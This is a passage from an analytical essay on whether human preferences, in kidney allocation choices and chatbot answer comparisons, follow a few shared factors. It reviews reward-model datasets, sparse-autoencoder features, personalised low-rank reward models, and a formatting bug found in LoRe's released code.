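We can use these figures to estimate how much of the disagreement is personal inconsistency. A person with stability $s$ who is asked the same question twice gives different answers with probability $2s(1-s)$. If stability has mean $m$ and variance $v$ across people, this probability averages $2(m-m^2-v)$. Two different people disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of all answers that favour patient A.

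| Pair | Answers favouring patient A | Average stability | Same person gives different answers | Two people give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 20% | 47% |
| 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 17% | 40% |

In all three pairs, people contradict themselves about two fifths as often as they disagree with each other. So if each person answers a divisive question only once, roughly 40 per cent of the apparent disagreement could be personal inconsistency, and the other 60 per cent reflects lasting differences between people. This is a rough estimate from a small American sample whose members had nothing at stake, and it applies only to hard cases.

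People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. Their choices were less stable when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients about equally, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent. The small gap surprised them, but the comparison probably understates people's consistency, because each same-person model used only one session, while the models of different people used all of a person's sessions and so contained less random error. Even when simulated participants followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed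 only 89 per cent of the time.

### Reasons that a weighted sum misses

Some apparent inconsistency may be consistent reasoning that the model can't represent. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation and asked them to explain their choices between patients. Many said they thought in terms of weights, but their explanations often didn't fit a weighted sum.

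Some participants cared whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. A weighted sum can represent this if the number is replaced with a yes or no. Two others thought dependents mattered only if they or the patient were young, which requires an extra term that combines the two features. Seven participants set aside small differences, which is harder to represent. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by a five-year difference in expected life. This resembles the threshold rule that Tversky proposed for gambles. Recoding the individual patients cannot turn it into a weighted sum, because whether a feature counts depends on both patients.

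The interviews give some support to the within-person claim. In difficult comparisons, eight of the 20 participants named a single deciding feature, and four added up points for each patient. But in one comparison, one participant decided by years of life gained and another by time on the waiting list. If this is typical, each person may use few criteria while the crowd uses many.

Four participants also changed their minds about a feature's relevance while explaining it. Such changes could cause some of the inconsistency in repeated choices, although the interview itself may have prompted participants to reconsider. People's accounts of their reasoning are also imperfect evidence of how they choose, and Keswani and colleagues noticed that many participants confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend.

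*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds individual models from decision rules like these and reports high accuracy on kidney choices that were not used to fit them. But accuracy is a weak test of whether a model captures how someone reasons. A person who ignores small differences and a person who adds up weighted features will choose the same patient whenever one is clearly better on the features that matter most, so a model of either person can predict most of the other's choices.

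## What predicts the winner between two chatbot answers

Researchers who want to explain why people prefer one chatbot answer to another must first discover how the answers differ, since they can differ in any way that two texts can. The Moral Machine's designers didn't need this step because they decided in advance how the characters could differ.

Developers use these choices to train reward models, which score answers. They adjust the scores until the answers people chose are likely to win under the Bradley–Terry model, then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. This method assumes the pooled claim, because each answer has the same score for everybody.

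### Three collections of choices

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where visitors type any question they like, read answers from two language models and vote for the better one.

PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, has more varied participants and more serious topics. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses its 1,396 participants, who were born in 75 countries. Each held about six conversations, some on any subject they liked and others about their values or a controversial issue. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. Researchers can turn these ratings into pairwise choices by counting the higher-rated answer as the winner.

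The third dataset, Community Alignment, comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The annotators picked the best of four answers each time, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations. A single language model generated all the answers, and it was instructed to make most of them reflect diverse values.

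### Twenty-one kinds of reason

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, collected and sorted likely reasons for 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena. The voters had not given reasons, so the researchers showed the language model GPT-4o each question, both answers and the vote, and asked it for the most likely stylistic reasons. It produced 4,469 labels, from "conciseness" to "engagement with humor". GPT-4o then merged similar labels into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1 per cent of the votes.

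Most votes have two labels. Clarity applies to 48 per cent of votes, thoroughness to 39 per cent and accuracy to 29 per cent, while humour applies to just over 1 per cent. The shares vary by topic. Humour rarely applies in questions about computer science, for example, but is more common in questions about the arts.

Vodrahalli and colleagues report that the 21 categories cover more than 89 per cent of the distinct labels, but the counts they list for the categories add up to 2,752 of the 4,469 distinct labels, or 62 per cent. The 89 per cent figure probably counts each label as often as GPT-4o used it.

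The 89 per cent is a share of labels, not of votes that anyone could have predicted. GPT-4o had the result of each vote before it gave a reason, and it could have given a reason for the opposite result. The list includes both thoroughness, which can explain a win for the longer answer, and conciseness, which can explain a win for the shorter one. Someone who knows only that people value both cannot predict which answer will win, even if the list covers every vote.

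Vodrahalli and colleagues' rankings of language models by category have the same problem. GPT-3.5 came first for conciseness, and GPT-4, the overall winner, came third. But the votes labelled "concise" are mostly those in which GPT-4o attributed the win to conciseness, so models that write short answers will do well among them almost by definition.

To check the labels, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people 20 pairs of answers each, told them which answer most people preferred, and asked why. Participants could tick several options from a list containing GPT-4o's reason for that pair, four reasons taken from other pairs, and "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70 per cent of the time and "other" only 8 per cent. The researchers conclude that the 21 categories cover over 90 per cent of real preferences. The 70 per cent figure is good evidence that human readers find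 the reasons plausible. The 8 per cent figure is much weaker evidence of coverage, because participants were explaining choices they had not made, and someone who has already ticked a plausible reason has little need to tick "other" as well.

A harder test is whether written reasons can reproduce new choices. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose principles from a set of choices, kept a short list of those that best reproduced the choices, and had a language model use the list to judge other pairs. On ordinary choices, GPT-4o agreed with people about as well without the list as with it. The researchers then reversed every choice in a set of 648, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew about human taste. On the half they had not used to find the principles, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 61 per cent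 of the time with the list and 34 per cent without it.

A few written principles therefore help predict the choices, although 61 per cent is not far above chance. Findeis and colleagues warn that different lists may explain the same choices equally well, and that a good fit does not prove that anyone followed the principles. Like the names that psychologists give to factors, the principles are open to reinterpretation.

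### Features learned from the answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, first analyze how the answers differ and use people's choices only at the end. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 1,536) that a language model uses to represent a text. They then subtract one answer's list from the other's to describe numerically how the two answers differ.

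A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features from which it can approximately rebuild these differences. It can use an average of only about four features per pair and sets the rest to zero. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of the trait it represents and negative if the second does.

At this stage the features are only patterns of numbers. To name a feature, the researchers give a language model five pairs of answers with large values for that feature and have it describe what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request". Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass this test.

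Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the choices:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\sum_j \beta_j z_j+\gamma\ell)}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the pair's value on feature $j$, $\beta_j$ is that feature's weight, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The researchers include $\ell$ because people often prefer longer answers. The constant $\alpha$ allows for a general tendency to pick the first answer.

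This is nearly the weighted-sum model, except that the autoencoder sets small feature values to zero, much as people who follow Tversky's threshold rule ignore small differences between gambles. The regression could therefore, in principle, predict a cycle, which an ordinary weighted sum cannot.

### How well the features predict

Movva and colleagues fitted the method separately to each of seven datasets. Besides the three already described, the main ones were HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a set of Reddit comments in which upvotes decided the winner. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, so the results concern taste and judgement.

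They measured predictions by the area under the curve (AUC). Given one comparison that the first answer won and one that the second answer won, the AUC is the chance that the model gives the first answer a higher probability of winning in the comparison it won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. As a benchmark, they also trained a reward model, which can use anything in the question and the answers, but its scores come without explanations.

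| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

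On average, the 32 features achieve 67 per cent of the reward model's gain over chance, and 84 per cent of the gain from the full embeddings. Reducing 1,536 numbers to 32 therefore loses little of what the embeddings can predict.

The high share for Chatbot Arena partly reflects how little the reward model can predict there. Even on Community Alignment, where it does better, it picks the winner only 68.6 per cent of the time, and a model more than twice as large reached 68.7 per cent. The remaining choices may depend on factors no model has found, on disagreement between annotators, or on inconsistency in individual annotators' judgments. For PRISM, the researchers predicted only the choice between each participant's highest-rated and lowest-rated answers, which should be easier to predict than a choice between two answers the participant liked about equally.

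The features may predict poorly on HH-RLHF partly because they describe only the answers. Whether an answer should ask for clarification, for example, depends on what the user asked. When Movva and colleagues let the embeddings of questions and answers interact, the AUC for HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

Annotators' explanations provide a further check because the method never uses them. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment, 60 per cent of the explanations mentioned at least one of the four features that the method had found active in that pair, compared with 33 per cent for four inactive features picked at random. This is moderate support for the features, because a language model did the matching and many explanations matched by chance.

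### Few features per comparison, more overall

The researchers chose to use four features per comparison, partly to make the features easy to interpret. The whole dataset needs more, because one pair of answers may differ in formatting and tone, and the next in whether they refuse the request. There are 35,960 ways to choose four features from 32. Someone who considered only four differences at a time would still need a weight for each of the 32 features to judge every pair.

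Movva and colleagues chose to use 32 features. They also tried 16, 64 and 128, and found that using more than 32 did not improve predictions. But on Community Alignment, a language model could reliably describe 72 distinct features out of 128, compared with 24 out of 32. The answers differ in many more ways than are needed to predict people's choices. An earlier abstract of this work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025), reports that five to ten concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict in six datasets.

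The regression gives everyone the same weights, so apart from the small values set to zero, the 32 features add up to one utility per answer. Using 32 features therefore doesn't mean that the pooled choices have 32 dimensions, just as the six criteria that Ana, Ben and Chi shared produced a table of rank one. The number of features indicates how much we need to know about a new answer to estimate its utility. We can't tell from it how many features any one annotator uses, or whether annotators weigh them differently.

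We also cannot compare these 32 features directly with the 21 categories of reasons, because the reasons mostly name perceived qualities, while the features describe the text. In PRISM, participants rated the importance of seven such qualities, including factuality and creativity, before their conversations. Chen and colleagues found that people who gave a quality higher priority tended to favour answers from models that other participants saw as strong on it. But they did not favour answers that scored higher on a text measure designed to match that quality. Length, formatting and refusals, which the survey never asked about, were at least as closely related to the ratings as those measures were. A person who asks for clarity may therefore be responding to headings and lists without mentioning them.

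### Features that win in one dataset and lose in another

If a few general factors drove people's choices between answers, those factors should have similar effects in every dataset. Across datasets, people do tend to prefer direct answers that stay on topic, and they tend to prefer structured formatting to plain paragraphs. Most of the other preferences that Movva and colleagues found are specific to one dataset, and some reverse direction between datasets.

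Because the features had been learned separately for each dataset, a language model was used to look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of the five main datasets. Flippant jokes raise an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone is a clear advantage on Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it is the largest disadvantage of all the features compared. Reddit users like a critical stance that emphasises harms, while the annotators of Community Alignment dislike it.

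The effect of refusing a request also differs between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, an answer that refuses the user's request wins 31 percentage points less often than the other answer, with length held constant. Many of these refusals are correct responses to sexual or harmful requests. In HH-RLHF, an answer that goes along with a violent or illegal request wins 14 points less often. Findeis and colleagues had earlier found a similar reversal, in which answers that put neutrality ahead of information won 58 per cent of the time in PRISM and 41 per cent on Chatbot Arena.

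Developers often mix preference datasets, which can hide a strong factor if the datasets show opposite preferences. If refusals win 30 per cent of comparisons in one dataset and 70 per cent in another of the same size, fitting a model with a single weight for refusals to both will set that weight near zero.

A single feature can also strongly affect trained models. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing would give 25 per cent), and its other abilities did not get worse. The same change moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on the Arena's rating scale.

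These reversals are evidence against a universal set of weights, but they don't necessarily require many dimensions. Reddit and Chatbot Arena tend to be on one side and the other three datasets on the other, so one additional axis, from casual and permissive to careful and formal, might explain much of the conflict. Testing this would require fitting all the datasets together. It is also unclear from the data whether preferences differ because the people differ or because the context does. The same person may enjoy a joke on Reddit but not want one in a conversation about abortion.

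### People's values and the models' answers

All these results depend on the answers people could choose from, so Zhang and colleagues asked whether language models give answers varied enough to reveal people's preferences. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived by factor analysis from the World Values Survey, a series of international surveys with questions about topics such as the importance of God in people's lives and their national pride.

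The first dimension contrasts traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties and deference to authority, with secular-rational values, which place less weight on these and more on reason. The second contrasts survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, with self-expression values, such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in political decisions. Survival values are associated with low trust in others.

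Critics doubt that the dimensions mean the same thing everywhere. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods argued in 2016 that the survey questions behind them fit together in comparable ways only in some rich democracies. Welzel and Inglehart replied that national averages can form a meaningful pattern even when individuals' answers do not. Even if that justifies using the dimensions to describe countries, they may not describe how individuals differ.

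The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for Zhang and colleagues, 3,000 in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for help with a wedding toast, and picked one of four answers to each. For most requests, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of one of the two dimensions, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. The researchers scored each choice 1 if it leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it leaned towards the opposite end, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

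People's positions were spread widely around the balanced centre in all five countries. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used a language model to score the answers. In English, nearly all the models' positions were in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. To measure the overlap, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41 per cent of people were at or above both.

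The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone picked the default answer, because that answer usually leaned the same way as the models and would have given one side two options. Americans picked the default 61 per cent of the time, and Indians, who picked it least, did so 35 per cent of the time. The 59 per cent figure therefore does not mean that 59 per cent of people dislike the models' answers.

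The exclusion also makes individual positions very uncertain. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of requests, an average American's position on each is based on about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the three remaining answers would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. Much of the spread between people could therefore be due to chance, whereas the models' positions average over many more answers. The difference between the two groups' centres is more certain, because random choices cannot explain why the models are in one corner and people are centred on the balanced position.

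The two dimensions hardly distinguished the five countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because requests for writing help or travel tips are less political than World Values Survey questions. Factors that separate countries on one set of questions may therefore matter little on another, which is a reason to test them on the choices being studied.

### Factors that the options conceal

In a weighted sum, the utility gap between two answers is

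$$u_A-u_B=\sum_k w_k\,(x_{A,k}-x_{B,k})$$

where $w_k$ is the weight on factor $k$ and $x_{A,k}$ is how much of it answer A has. If the two answers have the same amount of a factor, its term is zero whatever the weight. If this is true of every pair in the data, no number of choices can reveal the weight, and people who care a great deal about the factor look exactly like people who do not care at all.

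When answers differ only slightly on a factor, its influence is almost as hard to detect as when they don't differ at all. Suppose someone gives equal weight to directness and religious content and always picks the answer with the higher utility, and that the differences between answers on the two factors are independent and normally distributed. If the differences are typically ten times larger on directness, a model that uses only directness will predict 97 per cent of the person's choices, and a researcher might conclude that one factor is enough. If the differences are equally large on both factors, the same model will predict only 75 per cent of that person's choices.

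Most datasets sample the answers independently from one or more language models. Random sampling makes these answers differ, but often only in wording. For the everyday requests in the survey, Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time and one reflecting survival values 30 per cent of the time. At a rate of 15 per cent, a PRISM participant with six conversations would see a traditional answer in fewer than one of them on average.

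Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which makes an answer less likely if the set already contains a similar one. They asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The model can avoid repeating earlier answers because they are in its context when it writes the next one. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53 per cent, although the instruction mentioned neither.

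To see whether this helps in learning preferences, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model that always picked the answer closest to one chosen value, such as tradition. With one fixed criterion, this is about as simple as a preference can be. They used several methods to train a chatbot on these choices and measured how often its new answers reflected the value more than its old ones did. A score of 50 per cent means no change.

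For tradition, with a common training method and the smaller of two chatbots, the result was 49 per cent with ordinary samples from one model, 56 per cent with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and 81 per cent with negatively correlated answers from one model. Across all values, training methods and chatbots, the negatively correlated answers beat PRISM's in 31 of 32 comparisons. The same language model made the choices and judged the results, so the exact percentages depend on how it interprets each value, but it did both under every kind of sampling.

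In the human data, too, the features found partly depend on which answers annotators could choose between. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction to talk about their values, yet Movva and colleagues found different kinds of features in the two datasets. The PRISM answers differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question, while the Community Alignment answers differed more in content, such as whether they emphasised tradition, technology or community.

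Asking for varied answers can also create differences that seldom matter in ordinary use. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability win 34 percentage points less often, although three quarters of the annotators place themselves at the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that these answers lose because they stray from the request, not because annotators oppose environmental protection. When a beginner asked for help building a website, one answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting, and the annotator chose another that explained how to start.

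## Personalised reward models: do people differ along a few shared directions?

When two people want different things from a chatbot, a reward model that gives each answer one score must be wrong for at least one of them. Personalised reward models instead score answers separately for each person, and many are built on the assumption that people's preferences differ along a few shared directions.

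### How often annotators agree

Personalisation can achieve little if people mostly agree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, made by the five annotators who had judged the most pairs. At least one annotator disagreed with the others on 49 per cent of pairs, and the five split three to two on 27 per cent.

If all five annotators judged every pair, they were unanimous on 51 per cent of the pairs, split four to one on 22 per cent and split three to two on 27 per cent. Two annotators picked at random agree with probability 0.6 in a four-to-one split and 0.4 in a three-to-two split, so overall they agreed about 75 per cent of the time ($0.51+0.22\times0.6+0.27\times0.4$). With the same splits, annotators sided with the majority 85 per cent of the time on average, within the range of 81 to 87 per cent that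 Dong and colleagues report.

The data contain no repeated judgements, so it is unknown how often these annotators would make the same choice twice. Dong and colleagues suggest, by analogy with the reliability of questionnaires, that human consistency is probably no higher than 0.9, although a reliability of 0.9 does not mean making the same choice nine times in ten. If the annotators did repeat 90 per cent of their choices, inconsistency would account for 10 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement, or two fifths, the same share as in the study of kidney patients. If they repeated only 75 per cent, it would account for all 25, leaving nothing to personalise.

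People may also disagree less about summaries of Reddit posts than about chatbot answers on religion or abortion. PRISM includes such answers, but its participants wrote their own opening messages, so two people rarely judged the same pair of answers.

Many researchers instead use simulated users, who are perfectly consistent by design. In one simulated data set that Dong and colleagues examined, the users disagreed on every pair because the designers had given them opposite preferences. Methods that do well on simulated users may gain much less with real ones.

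### One score for people who disagree

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the drawback of using a single score for everyone. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer the other, a chatbot that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49 per cent of them, while one that knew who was asking could satisfy everybody.

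Personalisation helps less when people are inconsistent. If each person picks their usual favourite only 80 per cent of the time, predicting the more popular answer for everyone is right 50.6 per cent of the time, and even a perfect model of each person is right only 80 per cent of the time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who is choosing. They prove that ordinary preference learning combines choices across hidden contexts much as the Borda count does. This voting rule in effect scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins against all the alternatives.

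Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. Answer B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70 per cent. If all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would have the higher score. When people disagree, the model's ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the annotators saw.

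### Scores built from a few shared directions

The usual low-rank method starts from an embedding, $e(y)$, which represents an answer together with the question it responds to. It gives the answer a score for person $i$ of

$$s_i(y)=e(y)^\top V\,w_i$$

where $V$ contains $K$ directions that everybody shares and $w_i$ contains the person's $K$ weights. This is matrix factorisation, as in film recommendation, except that the model calculates an answer's factor values from its text. It has to, because almost every chatbot answer is new. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers and eight directions, the shared part has 32,768 numbers and each new person adds only eight.

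In the simplest case, there is only one direction. Suppose answer A has a value of 2 on it and answer B has 0.5. A person's score for A minus their score for B is then 1.5 times their weight on that direction, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts this difference into the probability that they choose A.

| Person | Weight | Score of A minus score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1.5 | 82% |
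| Chi | 0.2 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Ben | −1 | −1.5 | 18% |

If weights cannot be negative, the model cannot represent Ben, because everybody must lean towards A and people can differ only in how strongly. LoRe, one of the best-known methods of this kind, also requires each person's weights to add up to 1. With a single direction, everyone's weight is therefore 1, and the model predicts the same preferences for everyone.

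Adding a second direction that is the exact opposite of the first solves the problem. Ana puts all her weight on the first and Ben puts all his on the second, while Chi splits hers 0.6 to 0.4, for a net weight of 0.2 on the first. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with simulated users who had opposing tastes. With one direction, LoRe correctly predicted 50.9 per cent of held-out choices, about the same as guessing, while a method that allows negative weights predicted 89.0 per cent. With two directions, LoRe predicted 88.8 per cent.

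The number of axes along which people can differ therefore depends on the weights as well as on $K$. If the weights are non-negative and add up to one, people can differ along at most $K-1$ axes. With free weights they can differ along $K$, but those axes must also represent whatever people have in common. Suppose the weights are free, $K=1$, and most people like clear answers. The model can then represent someone who cares more about clarity, or less, or dislikes it, but it can't represent someone who likes clarity as much as everyone else and also prefers paragraphs to lists.

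The simulated users also show how $K$ can understate the number of criteria. Eldagla and colleagues built their 60 users from ten concepts, such as confidence and formatting, yet one direction predicted 89 per cent of choices, and accuracy levelled off by four directions. This is partly because the concepts overlap in the embedding. They chose the ten from a set of twelve, which by their measure spans only 5.19 independent directions.

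### The gains that researchers report

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the LORE method for similarity judgements) learns the shared directions from one set of people, then keeps them fixed and learns only the weights for each new person. The paper compares this approach with a single Bradley–Terry reward model on three data sets. One consists of simulated users who each score answers by a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, so these users can differ along at most ten directions.

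In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) allow weights of either sign and choose their questions more carefully. After each reply, the method finds the pair of answers for which the person's preference is most uncertain, given the current estimate of their weights, and asks about that pair next. It needed five replies from simulated users to beat an ordinary reward model. With real people, ten replies were enough to steer GPT-4o towards answers they preferred to its default ones 67 per cent of the time.

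Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, take about 550,000 pairs of answers and subtract the embedding of each rejected answer from that of the chosen one. They then find the directions along which these differences vary most, without using annotators' identities. They treat each of the top 100 as a separate reward model and use a few examples to decide how much weight to give each. Their "users" are attributes in a benchmark, such as humour or scientific rigour.

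*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to list reasons for choosing various options, condense them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth, and locate each dimension in an embedding. It then estimated how much weight a person gives each dimension from 20 of that person's choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films.

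| Method | Whose choices | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 2,000 simulated users with very diverse tastes | 93.8% correct | 86.4%, single model |
| Bose and colleagues | 40 annotators of Reddit summaries | 66.5% correct | 63.7%, single model |
| Bose and colleagues | 1,286 PRISM participants | 71.0% correct | 62.5%, single model |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | real users | preferred 67% of the time | GPT-4o's default answers |
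| Luo and colleagues | five benchmark attributes | 90.0% correct | 71.4%, single model |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | 153 people, moral dilemmas | 8.1 points more accurate | ten random directions |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | 152 people, films | 6.8 points more accurate | ten random directions |

Most of these comparisons do not separate personal preferences from shared ones. People may prefer a steered answer to GPT-4o's default because it suits them in particular or because most people would like it better. One way to tell is to show them answers steered by someone else's weights. The same problem applies to the named dimensions, because one that nearly everyone values, such as moral integrity, would help predict each person's choices even if everyone had the same weights.

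People's approval of a personal profile is weak evidence too. Wojtowicz and colleagues let some participants remove the model's wrong guesses about their taste in films. These participants clearly preferred the edited profile to one based on their choices alone, but the edited profile predicted their choices no better.

The principal components in Luo and colleagues' method describe how answers differ, not how people differ. For example, answers might vary greatly in length even if everyone prefers the same length. With the model in the table, 100 random directions reached 84.8 per cent, so nearly three quarters of the gain came from having many directions to choose from. With a larger model, the better of two kinds of random direction gave only about a third of the gain, so the principal components contributed more.

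Barreto and colleagues use much the same weighted sum and report that its advantage over a single model grows with the number of raters and with how much they disagree. They also prove a bound on how far the error measured in training can be from the error on the whole population. The bound never falls to zero if the number of raters is fixed, however many comparisons each makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater.

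That advice suits a model of the preferences people share. But if nearly everyone makes only one comparison, the data contain almost no information about which preferences go together in the same person, so a model cannot learn the directions along which people differ.

### Where the assumption comes from

In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) predict a person's preferences from traits such as age and education. They assume that the matrix linking these traits to an answer's embedding has low rank. To justify this, they cite four papers for "empirical findings" that a few latent factors often govern variation in human preferences.

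The oldest paper, by Edward Hu and colleagues in 2021, introduced LoRA, an efficient way to fine-tune language models. Fine-tuning changes large tables of numbers inside the model, and LoRA restricts each change to a table of low rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a change of rank eight takes 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. This low rank is a property of changes to the model's weights. LoRA can train a model on one person's choices or a million people's, so its success isn't evidence of how people differ.

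The second, by Chanwoo Park and colleagues in 2024, is about learning from people with different preferences. Lee and colleagues elsewhere describe it as imposing a group structure on people and training a reward model for each group, so the structure is an assumption. A third paper, by Fan, Kwon and Zhu in 2025, is about measuring uncertainty in rankings when preferences differ.

LoRe also assumes a low rank, but it tests the resulting model on real people, so its results are relevant evidence.

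Lee and colleagues' experiments are a fair test of a method that exploits low rank, but they do not test whether human preferences have low rank, because they use constructed preferences. In simulations with preferences of rank one, three or five, the method beat others that do not exploit low rank. Lee and colleagues followed the same procedure with a public benchmark, using real chatbot answers but again constructing the preferences. The method's advantage shrank as the true rank rose.

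Shenfeld and colleagues support the same assumption with a 2011 study by Peter Rentfrow and colleagues, which described musical preferences with five factors. That study is at least about people's tastes, but finding five factors in music is weak evidence of how many underlie preferences between chatbot answers.

### An error in LoRe's code

LoRe did surprisingly well on PRISM. It predicted 71.0 per cent of choices both for people in the training data and for new people, from an average of fewer than four examples per person. Eldagla and colleagues found a likely reason when they ran LoRe's released code.

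The code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, which left brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could therefore identify the chosen answer by its lack of brackets. Testing on held-out choices did not reveal the error, because they contained the same marks. Held-out accuracy was about 98 per cent with the error. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, it fell to about 59 per cent, no better than the general-purpose reward model that LoRe starts from.

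The published figure was 71.0 per cent, not 98, so the released code does not reproduce it exactly. But Eldagla and colleagues report that the LoRe team told them privately that the error had affected the published accuracies. They also corrected a second mistake, in which code meant to keep the learned directions close to the original reward model's scoring direction used an unrelated set of numbers from inside the model instead.

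The re-examination did not cover the Reddit summaries, where LoRe beat a single model by 2.8 percentage points. Even if that gain is real, it may not come from the personal weights, because two models can also differ in how much they fit noise. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues' own method beat the corrected LoRe by 6.2 points only because it fitted less noise. LoRe correctly predicted 99.5 per cent of its training choices but only 61 per cent of new ones.

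### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues' method makes it possible to test personal weights directly. It splits each person's weights into an average that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

$$w_i=\bar w+\delta_i$$

As in the film models, a penalty keeps the deviations $\delta_i$ small. After fitting the model, the researchers set every $\delta_i$ to zero and checked how much accuracy fell. This removes the personal part and leaves a single reward model that is otherwise the same as the full one.

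The Community Alignment test used 200 English-speaking annotators with at least 50 comparisons each and a median of 225. The method predicted about 67 per cent of held-out choices, 3 percentage points more than the general-purpose reward model. Including the personal deviations lowered accuracy by 0.0007, or roughly six of about 9,000 test choices, with a standard deviation of 0.0019 across repeated fits and different numbers of directions. On PRISM, with 1,029 people, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than that of another person chosen at random.

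Removing the penalty made no difference, so it was not hiding a personal effect. The result was also the same for the 37 annotators with at least 250 comparisons. For 60 new people, the researchers kept the shared part fixed and learned only the deviations. After five comparisons, predictions were 1.2 points worse than when each new person was treated as average, and after 50 they were 0.5 points worse, although these differences were hardly larger than the variation between runs.

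The shared part, by contrast, carried over well to new people. The researchers split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a model to each. The first half's model predicted 67.0 per cent of the second half's choices, almost as many as the second half's own model, which predicted 67.2 per cent. This is good support for the pooled claim within one data set, but it does not extend across data sets. The shared direction from PRISM predicted only 59.8 per cent of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6 per cent for the general-purpose model.

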